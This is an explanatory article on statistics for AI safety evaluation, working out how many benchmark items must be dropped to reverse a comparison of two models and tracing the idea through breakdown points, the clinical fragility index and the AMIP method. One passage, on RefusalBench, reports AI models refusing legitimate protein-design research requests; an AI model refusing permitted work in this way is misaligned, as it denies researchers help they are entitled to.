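# How many benchmark items must be dropped to reverse a safety comparison? Finite-sample breakdown points for AI evaluation

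## A safety comparison written as a regression

A safety benchmark is a fixed set of prompts, questions or tasks that evaluators give an AI model to see how often it responds unsafely. Developers, government institutes and academics run the same benchmark on several models and often conclude that one model is safer than another. The sign-flip count is a check on such conclusions. It is the smallest number of benchmark items that an analyst would have to leave out for the same analysis to favour the other model. It is related to the breakdown point in classical robust statistics, which is the smallest share of data that must be corrupted before an estimate can become arbitrarily wrong. Since 2020, researchers have built algorithms that compute or bound the count for many kinds of regression.

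Those algorithms exist because regressions can be complicated, but comparing two models on the same pass/fail items is simple enough that we can calculate by hand how many items must be dropped.

### From answers to a table of scores

Evaluators send every item to every model, and a person or an automated judge (usually another language model with grading instructions) marks each answer, in the simplest case as "safe" or "unsafe". In *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026) arrange the results of six safety benchmarks as grids, with a row for each model, a column for each item, and a 1 or a 0 in each cell. The grid for HarmBench, a set of 400 harmful requests, covers 77 models and so has 30,800 cells. A regression needs the same information in a long table, where each row lists an item, a model and a score. This is also the format used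 by evalstats, a software package for small evaluations that Arawjo (2026) built in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*.

Take a benchmark of 200 items and two models, and write 1 for an unsafe response and 0 for a safe one. The results are these:

| | B safe | B unsafe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A safe | 160 | 20 | 180 |
| A unsafe | 8 | 12 | 20 |
| Total | 168 | 32 | 200 |

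A model's unsafe-response rate is the share of items on which it responded unsafely. For A this is 20 out of 200, or 10%, and for B it is 32 out of 200, or 16%. A looks safer by six percentage points.

### The claim as the sign of a coefficient

A regression writes each score as a sum of effects plus a remainder that the effects leave unexplained. A coefficient is the estimated size of one effect. For two models on shared items the regression can be as small as this:

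score of model m on item i = constant for item i + β × (1 if m is B, 0 if m is A) + remainder

The constant for each item is the item fixed effect. Some prompts elicit unsafe responses from nearly every model and others from none. The fixed effect accounts for that difference, so the regression compares the models only within the same item. The model-comparison coefficient is β. If it is positive, B is unsafe more often and the evaluator reports that A is safer; if it is negative, the evaluator reports the reverse.

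Subtracting A's score from B's on each item cancels the item constant and leaves the paired difference, which is +1 on the 20 items where only B was unsafe, −1 on the 8 where only A was, and 0 on the other 172. Least squares, the usual way of fitting a regression, estimates β as the average of these differences, (20 − 8)/200 = 0.06, which is the same six points as before.

Many analysts prefer logistic regression for scores of 0 and 1 because it works with odds and cannot predict a rate below zero or above one. Using it here changes the size of the estimate but not its sign. With item fixed effects, the standard version for matched pairs gives an estimate equal to the logarithm of 20/8, about 0.92, which is positive because 20 is larger than 8.

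### The ordinary analysis

The standard error of the six-point difference is the typical amount it would vary if the evaluator repeated the study with new items. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends computing it from the paired differences by dividing their variance by the number of items and taking the square root. Here the variance is about 0.137 and the standard error about 0.026, or 2.6 points. The usual 95% confidence interval (the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors) runs from 0.9 to 11.1 points, which excludes zero.

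This verdict depends on pairing, because treating the two columns of scores as unrelated samples would give a standard error of 3.4 points and an interval from −0.6 to 12.6, which includes zero. Pairing reduces the standard error because the models tend to fail on the same items. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, quantifies this gain for HumanEval, a coding benchmark of 164 questions. For typical pairs of models near 50% accuracy, a difference must reach about 11 points to be significant without pairing and about 8 with it. If the evaluator also averages over many answers to each question, 2 to 4 points are enough.

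The p-value is the probability of a result at least as lopsided as the one observed if the two models were equally safe. For pass/fail scores, the exact sign test computes it directly from the 28 items on which the models disagree. If the models were equally safe, each of these items would be equally likely to be "only A unsafe" or "only B unsafe", and a split of 20 to 8 or more uneven, in either direction, would have probability 0.036. (*MameLoshnLM* (2026), an evaluation of a Yiddish language model, calls the same calculation McNemar's exact test.) Alternatively, dividing the estimate by its standard error gives 2.29, which corresponds to a p-value of 0.022 under the normal distribution. The two p-values differ a little at this sample size, but both are below the customary 0.05.

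All of this assumes that the items are exchangeable, meaning that their joint probability distribution would be the same in any order. Miller starts by assuming that items are drawn independently from one large population of possible questions, which makes them exchangeable, but the items in a benchmark with ten rewordings of one request may well not be.

### How many items must go

The sign-flip count, k_sign, is the smallest number of data points that must be removed for the refitted coefficient to change sign. In the example, the data points are items, and removing an item removes both models' scores on it.

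The paired differences add up to 12. Dropping an item on which the models agree doesn't change that sum, and dropping one where only A was unsafe raises it. Dropping one of the 20 items where only B was unsafe lowers it by one. Removing 12 of those 20 leaves the models tied, with 8 items against each, and removing a thirteenth reverses the sign. On the remaining 187 items, A is unsafe 20 times (10.7%) and B 19 times (10.2%). So k_sign is 13 items, and the sign-flip share, which is k_sign divided by the original 200 items, is 6.5%. Any 13 of the 20 items work, so there are 77,520 different sets of the minimum size.

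The same reasoning covers every comparison of two models on shared pass/fail items. Let b be the number of items where only B was unsafe and c the number where only A was, with b larger than c. The sum of differences is b − c, no single removal lowers it by more than one, and it has to reach −1. At least b − c + 1 removals are therefore necessary. They are also sufficient as long as the benchmark contains that many items of the right kind, which is so whenever c is at least 1. Now, b − c is just B's total of unsafe responses minus A's, since the items both models failed appear in both totals and cancel. Hence

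k_sign = (B's unsafe total) − (A's unsafe total) + 1

and 32 − 20 + 1 = 13. If c is zero, A never failed where B succeeded. Then no removal can do more than produce a tie, and the count does not exist.

A reader who has only two published rates and the number of items can thus work out the count, provided A failed at least one item that B passed. The sign-flip share is the gap between the rates plus one item's worth, here 6% plus 0.5%. The standard error and the p-value need more than that, because they depend on how far the two models' failures overlap. The three benchmarks below all have 200 items, with 20 unsafe responses from A and 32 from B:

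| Both unsafe | Only B unsafe | Only A unsafe | Paired standard error | Exact p-value | k_sign (items) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | 13 | 1 | 1.8 points | 0.002 | 13 |
| 12 | 20 | 8 | 2.6 points | 0.036 | 13 |
| 0 | 32 | 20 | 3.6 points | 0.13 | 13 |

The evidence for a real difference goes from strong to weak while the count stays where it is.

Reversing a sign also requires dropping many more items than losing statistical significance does. In the running example, making B look safer requires dropping 13 items, but dropping only one of the 20 leaves a split of 19 to 8 and raises the exact p-value to 0.052, above the 0.05 threshold.

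Analysts should state the unit of removal each time, because deleting single scores instead of whole items can change the count. With item fixed effects, the count stays the same, because an item with only one score left provides no comparison between A and B. Without them, the count becomes 14 scores. After 13 deletions from B's unsafe responses, B's rate is 19 out of 187, still slightly above A's 20 out of 200.

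With graded scores, such as harmfulness from 1 to 10, the totals no longer determine how many items must be dropped, because one item with a nine-point gap counts as much as nine items with a one-point gap. But the number is still easy to find for a plain average of paired differences. An analyst can sort the items by how strongly they favour A and remove them from the top until the sum of the remaining differences changes sign.

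### Regressions that evaluators fit

Published evaluations often use larger regressions than the two-model example. *Skewed Score* (Dubois, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), a framework from the UK AI Security Institute for checking automated graders, gives the example of a researcher choosing between two language models. Each model answers 50 open-ended questions, and a human and an automated grader both score every answer from 1 to 10. The regression has one coefficient for the grader and one for the model. With model A coded as +1 and model B as −1, the difference between them on the regression's underlying scale is twice the model coefficient. That difference is positive and its credible interval (the Bayesian counterpart of a confidence interval) excludes zero, so the researcher picks model A. The choice depends on the sign of one coefficient. A later version of the regression adds an effect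 for each item and terms for graders who are harsher on particular items. The data are simulated, so the example shows how the institute's researchers would analyse a comparison but is not evidence about any actual model.

*HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), from the same institute, uses real results to compare two 2024 models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on two coding and two reading benchmarks with between 257 and 3,498 items each. The benchmarks test capability, but the arithmetic would be the same for safety. Ordinary t-tests and the regression both favoured GPT-4o on DS-1000 (coding) and BoolQ (yes/no reading questions). The regression's intervals were 47–53% for GPT-4o against 34–40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet on DS-1000, and 80–83% against 75–78% on BoolQ.

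The HiBayES regression nests benchmarks within domains and domains within models, and it pulls the estimate for each benchmark towards the average of its group. Luettgau and colleagues do this to steady the estimates when data are scarce, but it complicates the sign-flip count. Removing an item from one benchmark also shifts the estimates for the others, so sorting the items once and removing them in order may not find the smallest set that flips the sign. Something similar happens in *Skewed Score* if removals leave one model with more scores from the lenient grader than the other. In both cases, the analyst has to search for the smallest set.

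Refusals give an example closer to safety practice. Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026), in *RefusalBench*, put 141 prompts about protein design to 19 models, five times each, and estimated how strongly the provider predicts a refusal. The odds of refusal were 21 times as high for Anthropic's models, with a 95% interval from 14.6 to 30.3 when the calculation groups responses by prompt, and from 5.7 to 77.6 when it groups them by model. An analyst who wanted a sign-flip count here would face the same choice, between dropping some of the 141 prompts and dropping some of the 19 models. (More refusal is not plainly safer in this benchmark. The prompts are meant as legitimate research requests at three levels of biological risk, and Weidener and colleagues argue that the refusal rate ranks models badly.)

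The regressions in *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026), which cover the safety benchmarks BBQ and SafetyBench, also include item effects. Each prompt gets a random intercept, a variant of the item constant that assumes all the constants come from the same distribution.

Many evaluations don't use regression explicitly. Arawjo cites a survey in which only 16% of more than 400 benchmark papers reported any statistics. But comparing two averages is equivalent to the small regression above, even when a paper doesn't write it that way.

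### Why count items when there is an error bar

An error bar describes the uncertainty in generalizing from a benchmark's questions to similar ones that haven't been written. NIST's *New Report*, a 2026 summary of guidance from the US standards agency, separates a model's accuracy on the fixed set of benchmark questions from its accuracy on the wider universe of similar questions, and notes that two models may differ significantly on the first but not on the second. The sign-flip count describes only the fixed set, so it requires no wider population and no assumption about how the items were chosen. It is debatable whether a result limited to the fixed set is interesting. Wang argues that on most evaluations people care about the underlying ability rather than the particular questions, so the analysis has to include the noise from sampling questions.

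Evaluators do have practical reasons to care about particular items, though, because benchmarks contain ambiguous prompts, harmless requests labeled as harmful, and answers that the judge misread. If an evaluator checks the 200 items and finds five that should never have been included, dropping them cannot reverse a result that takes 13 removals to reverse. If the evaluator finds 15, they would need to check which model each item favors. In the pass/fail case, correcting a wrong score has much the same effect as removing an item, since it moves the sum of differences by one. Correcting 13 of B's answers that were wrongly marked unsafe would be enough to reverse the result in the example.

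Safety benchmarks also tend to have few items that affect a ranking. Spagliardi and colleagues point out that only items where models disagree carry a meaningful ranking signal, and aligned models agree on most items. On the Anthropic Red Team benchmark, which has 1,000 items, 67 of the 77 models they studied gave safe responses more than 95% of the time. Each of those 67 therefore gave fewer than 50 unsafe responses, so if a comparison between two of them can be reversed at all, removing fewer than 50 items is enough. On HarmBench, which has 400 items, 19 models score between 95% and 100%, so a possible reversal between any two of them requires removing at most 20 items, few enough for one person to read in an afternoon.

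## From corrupted estimates to overturned decisions, 1968 to 2019

The sign-flip count comes from the older question of how many faulty measurements a data set can contain before an estimate computed from it becomes worthless. Frank Hampel introduced the term "breakdown point" for the answer in his 1968 doctoral thesis at Berkeley, then published a definition in *A General Qualitative Definition of Robustness* (1971).

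Hampel's thesis also developed what he later called the influence function, which approximates the effect of a little contamination on an estimate by a straight line. The approximation gets worse as contamination grows, and Hampel wanted a second number to indicate how far it could be trusted. The simplest one he could think of, as Hampel (2005) recalled in *Discussion of "Breakdown and Groups" by P. L. Davies and U. Gather*, was the distance to the nearest point at which the estimate becomes infinite. His rule of thumb was that the straight line is very accurate up to a quarter of that distance and still usable a little beyond half of it. (AMIP, a search method from 2020, relies on the same kind of approximation.)

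### The finite-sample definition

Hampel's definition applies to infinitely large samples and measures contamination as a distance between probability distributions. He saw no need for a single definition for finite samples, because "different needs require different definitions". David Donoho and Peter Huber nevertheless supplied one in 1983, and it requires only counting. Let X be a sample of n points and T(X) the estimate computed from it. The finite-sample breakdown point is

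ε*(T, X) = (1/n) × the smallest k for which sup |T(X′) − T(X)| = ∞

Here X′ ranges over every data set made by replacing k of the n points with arbitrary values, and "sup" is the upper limit on how far those replacements can move the estimate. If this limit is infinite, an adversary who controls k points can move the estimate as far as they like.

An adversary could also add k bad points to the n good ones, which makes the bad share k/(n + k), or delete k points without replacing them. Deletion gives the adversary less power than replacement. In a least-squares fit, an adversary who can replace points can imitate any deletion by moving the unwanted points onto the line fitted to the rest, where they don't change the fit, but one who can only delete points can't imitate every replacement.

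### Four estimates on seven points

For the seven points (1, 1), (2, 2) and so on up to (7, 7), the mean and median heights are both 4, and the least-squares line has a slope of 1.

Replacing the last height, 7, with 7,000 raises the mean to 1,003 and the slope to about 750, and a larger replacement would raise them further. One point can break either estimate, so both have a breakdown point of 1/n, here 1/7.

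The median is still 4. Even three replacements cannot move it outside the range of the original heights, because four of the seven values are still genuine. A fourth replacement can put a corrupted value in the middle. *The Breakdown Point* (Davies and Gather, 2007) gives the median's breakdown point for n values as (n + 1)/2, rounded down, divided by n. This is about one half, the highest possible for any estimate of a centre that shifts along with the data, because once half the points have been replaced, nothing in the data distinguishes the original half from the replacements.

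Least median of squares is the regression counterpart to the median. Ordinary least squares chooses the line that minimizes the sum of squared residuals, where a residual is the vertical distance from a point to the line. Least median of squares minimizes the median squared residual instead, so it can ignore almost half of the points. After two replacements in the example, five of the seven points still lie on the original line, so its median squared residual is zero. Any other line passes through at most three points, the two corrupted ones and one original, so its median squared residual is greater than zero.

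The adversary can succeed with three replacements, for example by moving the points at 5, 6 and 7 to heights of 4,001, 5,001 and 6,001. These points and the untouched point (1, 1) lie on a line with a slope of 1,000. The original line and the steep one now each contain four of the seven points, so the median squared residual is zero on both. If the original points had even a little scatter, the steep line would have the smaller median squared residual.

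| Estimate | Original value | After one replacement (7 → 7,000) | Replacements needed to break it | Breakdown point in large samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 4 | 1,003 | 1 of 7 | 0 |
| Median | 4 | 4 | 4 of 7 | 1/2 |
| Least-squares slope | 1 | about 750 | 1 of 7 | 0 |
| Least-median-of-squares slope | 1 | 1 | 3 of 7 | 1/2 |

Deleting points does not change the slopes in this example. All seven points lie on one line, so the least-squares slope stays at 1 whichever points an analyst removes, as long as two remain. No set of deletions reverses its sign, even though the least-squares estimate has the lowest possible breakdown point.

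Hampel sketched the least-median method in 1975, and Peter Rousseeuw published calculations of its breakdown point in 1984. A breakdown point of one half had seemed difficult to reach in regression because Ricardo Maronna showed in 1976 that a well-behaved class of methods could not exceed one divided by the number of dimensions. Statisticians disagree about whether a value near one half is worth pursuing. Hampel called the estimators that achieve it "pathological" and thought it more reasonable to relax the mathematical requirements that made them necessary. Xuming He (2005), in another *Discussion of "Breakdown and Groups" by P. L. Davies and U. Gather*, asked whether there are good reasons to aim for the highest possible breakdown point and answered "Usually not", since a procedure needs other qualities too.

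### Scores that cannot go to infinity

The classical definition is not very informative for benchmark scores. If every score lies between 0 and 1, so does the average, however an adversary changes the scores, and a difference between two averages lies between −1 and 1. The change in the formula can therefore never be infinite, so no k satisfies the definition. Davies and Gather require, as a condition of the definition, that possible estimates can lie arbitrarily far apart.

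Such averages are not perfectly robust. He points out that cutting off an estimator's values at −n and n produces one that never breaks down but is no more trustworthy than before. He recommends following the spirit of the breakdown point, which is the smallest share of contamination that could make a statistic "totally uninformative or unusable".

One possible repair is to count a bounded estimate as broken down when it reaches the end of its range. Hampel had bounded statistics in mind from the beginning, particularly correlations, which lie between −1 and 1. But this definition doesn't help with the 200-item comparison from the previous section, in which only B was unsafe on 20 items and only A on 8. The average paired difference takes 180 replacements to reach the nearer end of its range, +1, but seven are enough to make B look safer. Replacing an item on which only B was unsafe with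 one on which only A was unsafe lowers the sum of the differences by two, so seven replacements take it from 12 to −2.

Logistic regression has the opposite problem, because its estimate can become infinite without changing the conclusion. The estimate in that comparison is the logarithm of 20/8. Deleting the 8 items that count against A makes the estimate infinite, which is a breakdown in the classical sense, but it also makes A look even safer. Reversing the conclusion takes 13 deletions.

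Using a high-breakdown estimate, such as the median, does not solve the problem either. The two models agree on 172 of the 200 items, so the median paired difference is zero, and it would still be zero if B had failed on all of the other 28.

The sign-flip count therefore changes the definition in three ways. It allows only deletion, which evaluators can do by leaving an item out of the benchmark. It also depends on the data in hand, whereas the mean of 200 unbounded measurements has a breakdown point of 1/200 whatever the measurements are. Some classical breakdown points do vary with the sample. Davies and Gather give eleven numbers, five of them equal, for which a single replacement reduces a common measure of spread to zero. Without ties, that takes five replacements. Finally, the count treats a reversed decision as the failure, even if the estimate barely moves. The 13 deletions, for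 example, move the model-comparison coefficient from 0.06 to about −0.005.

### Tests whose verdict can flip

Other statisticians had already asked how much data it takes to change a decision. *Test Resistance* (Ylvisaker, 1977) addressed this question for significance tests, which either reject a null hypothesis (for instance, that two models are equally safe) or accept it. A test's resistance to rejection is the smallest share of the observations that can force a rejection whatever the other observations are, and its resistance to acceptance is defined in the same way for acceptance.

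For example, A and B disagree on 28 items. A one-sided sign test at the 5% level for whether B is worse rejects the null hypothesis if at least 19 of them count against B. Someone who controls 19 items (68%) can therefore force a rejection, and someone who controls 10 (36%) can prevent one. Ylvisaker proposed such figures as a supplement to significance levels, especially in large samples. However, they describe the test rather than the result, so they would be the same if all 28 items had counted against B.

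In 1990, Xuming He, Douglas Simpson and Stephen Portnoy made a test's breakdown point depend on the size of the effect. Their power breakdown function gives, for each possible true effect, the share of contamination that can move the test statistic to a value it would have if there were no effect. (Their level breakdown function starts from no effect and gives the contamination needed to imitate each possible effect.) Suppose that in the long run 20 of every 28 disagreements count against B. If 30% of the disagreements come from a contaminating source that always counts against A, the share against B falls to 0.7 × 20/28, or one half, which is the share expected if the models were equally safe. The power breakdown of the sign test at this effect size is therefore 30%. Xuming He later remarked that zero often has a special role for a test but has none for an estimator. The sign-flip count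 gives zero that role for a regression coefficient.

*Bounded influence and high breakdown point testing procedures in linear models* (1994) extends the analysis to tests of regression coefficients. In a Wald test, which compares a coefficient with its standard error, both kinds of breakdown depend on how robust the estimates of the coefficient and its variance are. Other tests resist one kind well and the other poorly.

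Zhang's later measure is even closer to the sign-flip count because it takes the observed data as given. Alexander, Baer and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Fragility measures for typical cases* as the smallest share of observations whose replacement reverses statistical significance in that sample. For the 28 disagreements, it is 2/28. Changing one of the 20 items against B leaves a split of 19 to 9, which is still significant in the one-sided test (p = 0.044), but changing a second leaves 18 to 10, which is not (p = 0.092).

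### The fragility index in clinical trials

Medical researchers use a measure that Alexander and colleagues show to be the same thing for trials with two groups and a yes-or-no outcome. Alvan Feinstein proposed an early form in 1990, which shifts two patients' outcomes while keeping the totals the same and records how much the estimated effect changes. In 2014, Michael Walsh and colleagues turned this idea into a count called the fragility index, the minimum number of patients whose outcome would have to change from a non-event to an event (such as death) for a significant result to lose significance. To calculate it, they change non-events to events one at a time in the group with fewer events, until the p-value from Fisher's exact test, a standard test for such data, is no longer below 0.05. Later versions allow changes in either group and either direction.

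Alexander and colleagues calculate the index for a study of 1,629 American smokers. Of the 428 who quit, 102 had died by 1992 (23.8%), compared with 216 of the 1,201 who continued (18.0%). Fisher's test gives a p-value of 0.01. The fragility index is 6, meaning that the difference would not be significant if six of the quitters who died had survived. Giving quitters the lower death rate takes many more changes: 26 changed outcomes, or 31 deletions if the analyst may only remove people. The main flaw in the comparison, which none of these numbers measures, is that it ignores how long people had smoked. When Alexander and colleagues control for years of smoking, the p-value rises to 0.41.

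Walsh and colleagues applied the index to 399 trials from leading medical journals and found a median of 8. Surveys of particular fields have found lower values. *The fragility index*, a survey of 123 trials in head and neck cancer, reports a median of 2 and an index of 0 in 42 of the trials. *Proceedings of Réanimation 2019, the French Intensive Care Society International Congress* (2019) include a survey of 166 trials in anaesthesia and critical care, which typically had about 200 patients each and had a median index of 3. *The Fragility of Statistically Significant Results in Randomized Clinical Trials for COVID-19* reports a median of 4 across 47 trials, but a median of 119 for the five vaccine trials among them.

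Small values of the index look most worrying when compared with the number of patients whose outcomes are unknown. In 71 of the 123 head and neck cancer trials, the index was no larger than the number of patients lost to follow-up. Those patients could in principle have overturned the result, but only if enough of them had the outcomes needed to reverse it.

### Does the index add anything to the p-value?

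Critics object that the fragility index largely restates the p-value and the sample size. The arithmetic supports them. A difference between two groups stops being significant at about 1.96 standard errors, and each changed outcome moves it by one divided by the size of the group. The index should therefore be close to

(z − 1.96) × standard error × size of the group in which outcomes change

where z is the observed difference divided by its standard error. In the smoking study, z is 2.62, the standard error is 0.0223 and the group has 428 members. The formula gives 6.3, and the actual index is 6.

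The index therefore also rises with trial size, even when the p-value stays the same. The standard error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so a trial four times as large has an index about twice as high. Trial size probably partly explains the high values in vaccine trials. In the head and neck cancer survey, the index has a correlation of 0.51 with sample size and −0.37 with the p-value. These correlations are only moderate, but each involves only one of the two quantities in the formula.

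Defenders of the index accept much of this. Alexander and colleagues write that its underlying concept is "largely the same as the *p* value". Their version gives negative values to results that start out nonsignificant, and they write that a positive index is equivalent to a p-value below the threshold. They value the index because a number of people is easier to interpret than a probability. *Are orthopaedic randomized controlled trials as statistically fragile as portrayed?* (Oeding, Ayeni and colleagues, 2024) describes it as a tool to augment p-values and confidence intervals. Alexander and colleagues add that requiring the index to exceed some positive minimum produces a stricter test with fewer false positives, which is true, but lowering the p-value threshold would do the same.

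The case for counting people is stronger when the number of doubtful outcomes is known. A reader can directly compare an index of 2 with ten missing patients, which is hard to do with a p-value of 0.03.

Like the breakdown point, the index depends on the most damaging selection of cases, which may be unusual ones. In the smoking study, all six people are quitters who died, a group that makes up only 6% of the participants. To address this weakness, Alexander and colleagues also propose the stochastic fragility index, which is the smallest group size at which more than half of all possible groups contain people whose changed outcomes could undo significance. This raises the count in the smoking study from 6 to 21. An earlier refinement by Baer and colleagues excludes outcome changes that are too improbable.

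The objection applies to the sign-flip count in a different form. When two models are scored on pass/fail items, an analyst can calculate the count from the gap between their totals, whatever the p-value.

That shortcut no longer works once a regression adjusts for other variables, because the effect of changing an observation then depends on more than its group and outcome. In the smoking study, after the adjustment for years of smoking, Alexander and colleagues find that changing ten outcomes would make the nonsignificant result significant. All ten people had quit and survived, as had hundreds of others, but these ten had smoked for unusually few years, so an analyst could not have identified them from the totals alone.

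## Searching for the few points that matter, 2020 to 2024

An analyst could find the smallest set of points whose removal reverses a sign by trying every set, but this takes too long even with modest data. Broderick, Giordano and Meager (2021), in *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric*, give the example of dropping 4 points out of 400. There are about 1.05 billion such sets, so at one second per regression the check would take more than 33 years. For 13 items out of 200, the number of sets is about 9 × 10¹⁹. Researchers therefore use shortcuts to propose one promising set, then refit the regression without it.

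### What deleting one point does

In least squares, the effect of deleting a single point follows from the original fit, with no need for a second one. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Most Influential Subset Selection*, trace the formula to work by Beckman and Trussell in 1974 and by Dennis Cook in 1977. For a straight line with an intercept, deleting point i lowers the slope by

(x_i − x̄) × e_i / [S × (1 − h_i)]

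Here x̄ is the average of the x values, e_i is the point's residual, and S is the sum of (x − x̄)² over all points. The point's leverage, h_i, equals 1/n + (x_i − x̄)²/S for a straight line. Leverage lies between 0 and 1 and measures how strongly a point pulls the line towards itself. If y_i rises by one unit, the height of the line at x_i rises by h_i.

A point matters most when it lies both far from the centre and off the line. But a point very far from the rest can have leverage h_i close to 1, so that the line passes almost through it and its residual is close to zero. Dividing by 1 − h_i corrects for this by enlarging the small residual.

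The formula is exact for one point but not for several, because deleting the first point moves the line and changes the effect of deleting the next. In a 1980 book on regression diagnostics, Belsley, Kuh and Welsch described how one outlier can hide the effect of another, which statisticians call masking. They proposed removing outliers one at a time and refitting after each. They wanted to find unusual observations in general, whereas the methods developed since 2020 look for the points that drive one chosen result.

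### AMIP: adding up influence scores

Broderick, Giordano and Meager first posted their method, the Approximate Maximum Influence Perturbation (AMIP), in 2020. It begins by giving every data point a weight of 1 if the point is kept and 0 if the analyst drops it. Weights in between have no practical meaning here, but allowing them lets the analyst use calculus to study deletion.

With weights w_n, the least-squares coefficients θ solve

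Σ w_n x_n (y_n − x_nᵀθ) = 0

where x_n is the list of explanatory variables for point n. Differentiating this equation with respect to one weight, at the original data where all weights are 1, gives

x_n e_n − (XᵀX) × ∂θ/∂w_n = 0, and therefore ∂θ/∂w_n = (XᵀX)⁻¹ x_n e_n

where X is the table of explanatory variables with one row per point. The entry of this vector that belongs to the coefficient of interest is the point's influence score, ψ_n. For the slope of a straight line it is (x_n − x̄) × e_n / S, the same as the exact formula without the division by 1 − h_n.

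Changing point n's weight from 1 to 0 lowers the coefficient by roughly the point's score, ψ_n, and dropping a set of points lowers it by roughly the sum of their scores. The k points with the largest scores have the largest sum of any set of size k, so an analyst can sort the scores and add them from the top until the sum exceeds the coefficient. For a negative coefficient, the analyst starts from the lowest score instead. If the sum never passes the coefficient, AMIP finds no set.

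The last step is to refit the regression without the chosen points. If the sign reverses, the refit confirms that removing those points is enough to reverse it, even if the approximation used to choose them was crude.

The same procedure works for any estimate that solves a smooth system of equations, including those from logistic regression and the Bradley–Terry model behind many language model leaderboards. It can also search for points whose removal changes an estimate's statistical significance instead of its sign. In *Could Dropping a Few Cells Change the Takeaways from Differential Expression?*, Shiffman, Giordano and Broderick (2023) adapted it to gene expression. They found thousands of genes for which dropping under 1% of the cells flips the result, and hundreds for which dropping a single cell does.

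### AMIP on the 200-item comparison

In the comparison from the first section, only B was unsafe on 20 items and only A was unsafe on 8. This example shows where the approximation is good and where it isn't. The true count is 13 in every row of this table.

| Regression | Unit removed | Influence score where only B was unsafe | AMIP's count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares | Item | 0.0047 | 13 |
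| Least squares | Single score | 0.00235 | 26 |
| Logistic | Item | 0.05 | 19 |

In the top row, an item's influence score is its paired difference minus the average difference, divided by the number of items. For an item with a paired difference of 1, the score is (1 − 0.06)/200 = 0.0047. Thirteen such scores sum to 0.0611, just above the coefficient of 0.06. Every item has the same small leverage, 1/200, so the formula can safely omit leverage.

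Single scores have far more leverage. A regression with item fixed effects estimates each item's constant from only two scores, one per model, so each score has a leverage of just over one half. AMIP therefore predicts only half the effect of deleting a score, and its count of scores to drop is twice the correct one. With m scores per item, each has a leverage of at least 1/m, so the problem shrinks when evaluators compare many models or repeat each prompt many times. Removing whole items avoids most of the problem. An item's influence score is the sum of the influence scores of its individual scores, because those scores share one weight.

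The logistic estimate is the logarithm of 20/8, or 0.916. Deleting one of the 20 items lowers it by about 1/20. AMIP assumes that each later deletion lowers it by the same amount, so it estimates that reversing the sign would require 19 deletions. But each deletion lowers the logarithm by more than the one before. An analyst who refits after every deletion along the sorted list, and not only at the size AMIP proposes, would find that 13 are enough.

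### Mexican households and Oregon patients

Broderick and colleagues tried AMIP on well-known economic experiments, including seven trials that expanded access to small business loans. In the largest trial, which covered about 16,500 households in Mexico, access to loans lowered business profits by an estimated 4.55 dollars per two weeks (adjusted for purchasing power), with a standard error of 5.88. Based on one household's influence score, dropping that household would raise the estimate by 4.95 dollars. Refitting without it gave a gain of 0.40 dollars, as predicted.

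The original estimate was less than one standard error from zero, so the trial had never established the sign. Dropping that one household cut the standard error from 5.88 to 3.19, which means it accounted for about 70% of the estimate's variance. Dropping 15 households, under 0.1% of the sample, produced a statistically significant gain of 7.03 dollars, with a standard error of 2.55. Dropping a single household also reverses the sign in the Ethiopian trial. In the Mongolian trial, the smallest of the seven, it takes 16 households, or 1.7% of the sample.

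Noise of this kind cannot explain the results for Medicaid, the American public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. In 2008 Oregon held a lottery for places in it, and a later survey compared winners with losers on seven measures of health. The winners did better on all seven, mostly with p-values well below 0.01. For example, winning raised the share of people who did not call their health poor by 2.9 percentage points (standard error 0.5). Dropping 156 of roughly 23,000 respondents (0.67%) reverses the sign of that effect. Across the seven measures, dropping between 74 and 286 respondents reverses the sign, which is under 1% of the sample for six measures and 1.2% for the other. For one measure, the number of days on which poor health did not interfere with usual activities, removing 11 people makes the result statistically insignificant.

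The refits confirmed AMIP's predictions in nearly all of these cases. The clearest failure was in a Bayesian hierarchical model of all seven loan trials, similar in structure to the *HiBayES* regression described earlier. Broderick and colleagues looked for the 0.5% of households whose removal would most reduce the estimated variation between countries. AMIP predicted a large fall, but the refit showed a large rise. AMIP's straight-line approximation is unreliable when a variance is close to zero, its lower limit.

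They also prove that, as the share of dropped points goes to zero, the error of the approximation shrinks faster than the effect it approximates. But they say the proof's constants are too loose to be useful, so an analyst can't use it to work out how large the error is in a given data set, and the refit is a better check.

### Why precise results can flip

The Oregon estimates are precise and yet fragile. To explain this, Broderick and colleagues compare three quantities. The signal is the distance the estimate has to move, which for a sign flip is its distance from zero. The noise is the standard error multiplied by the square root of the number of observations, n. (The multiplication removes the effect of sample size, so the noise settles at a fixed value as data accumulate.) The shape depends on the share of points dropped, α, and on how the influence scores are distributed. AMIP predicts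 a flip when

signal / noise ≤ shape

The shape can be at most √(α(1 − α)), which is 0.0995 when α is 1%. For normally distributed scores, the shape at the same α is 0.0266.

A 95% confidence interval uses the same ratio but a different threshold. It excludes zero when signal/noise is greater than 1.96/√n, which shrinks as n grows, while the shape does not. For normally distributed scores, the two thresholds are equal at about 5,400 observations. In larger samples, an estimate can be significant and still change sign when 1% of the data is dropped. In smaller samples, which include most safety benchmarks, a significant estimate should keep its sign without its most influential 1%, according to the approximation. In the Oregon example above, the estimate is nearly six standard errors from zero, but the ratio is only about 0.04.

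A very large benchmark would behave the same way. Suppose two models answer 20,000 items, and B alone gives an unsafe answer on 250 and A alone on 150. The gap is half a percentage point and the standard error is a tenth of a point, so A looks safer by five standard errors. Dropping 101 items, or about 0.5%, reverses the result. With ten times as many items and the same rates, the gap would be almost 16 standard errors, but dropping about 0.5% of the items would still reverse it.

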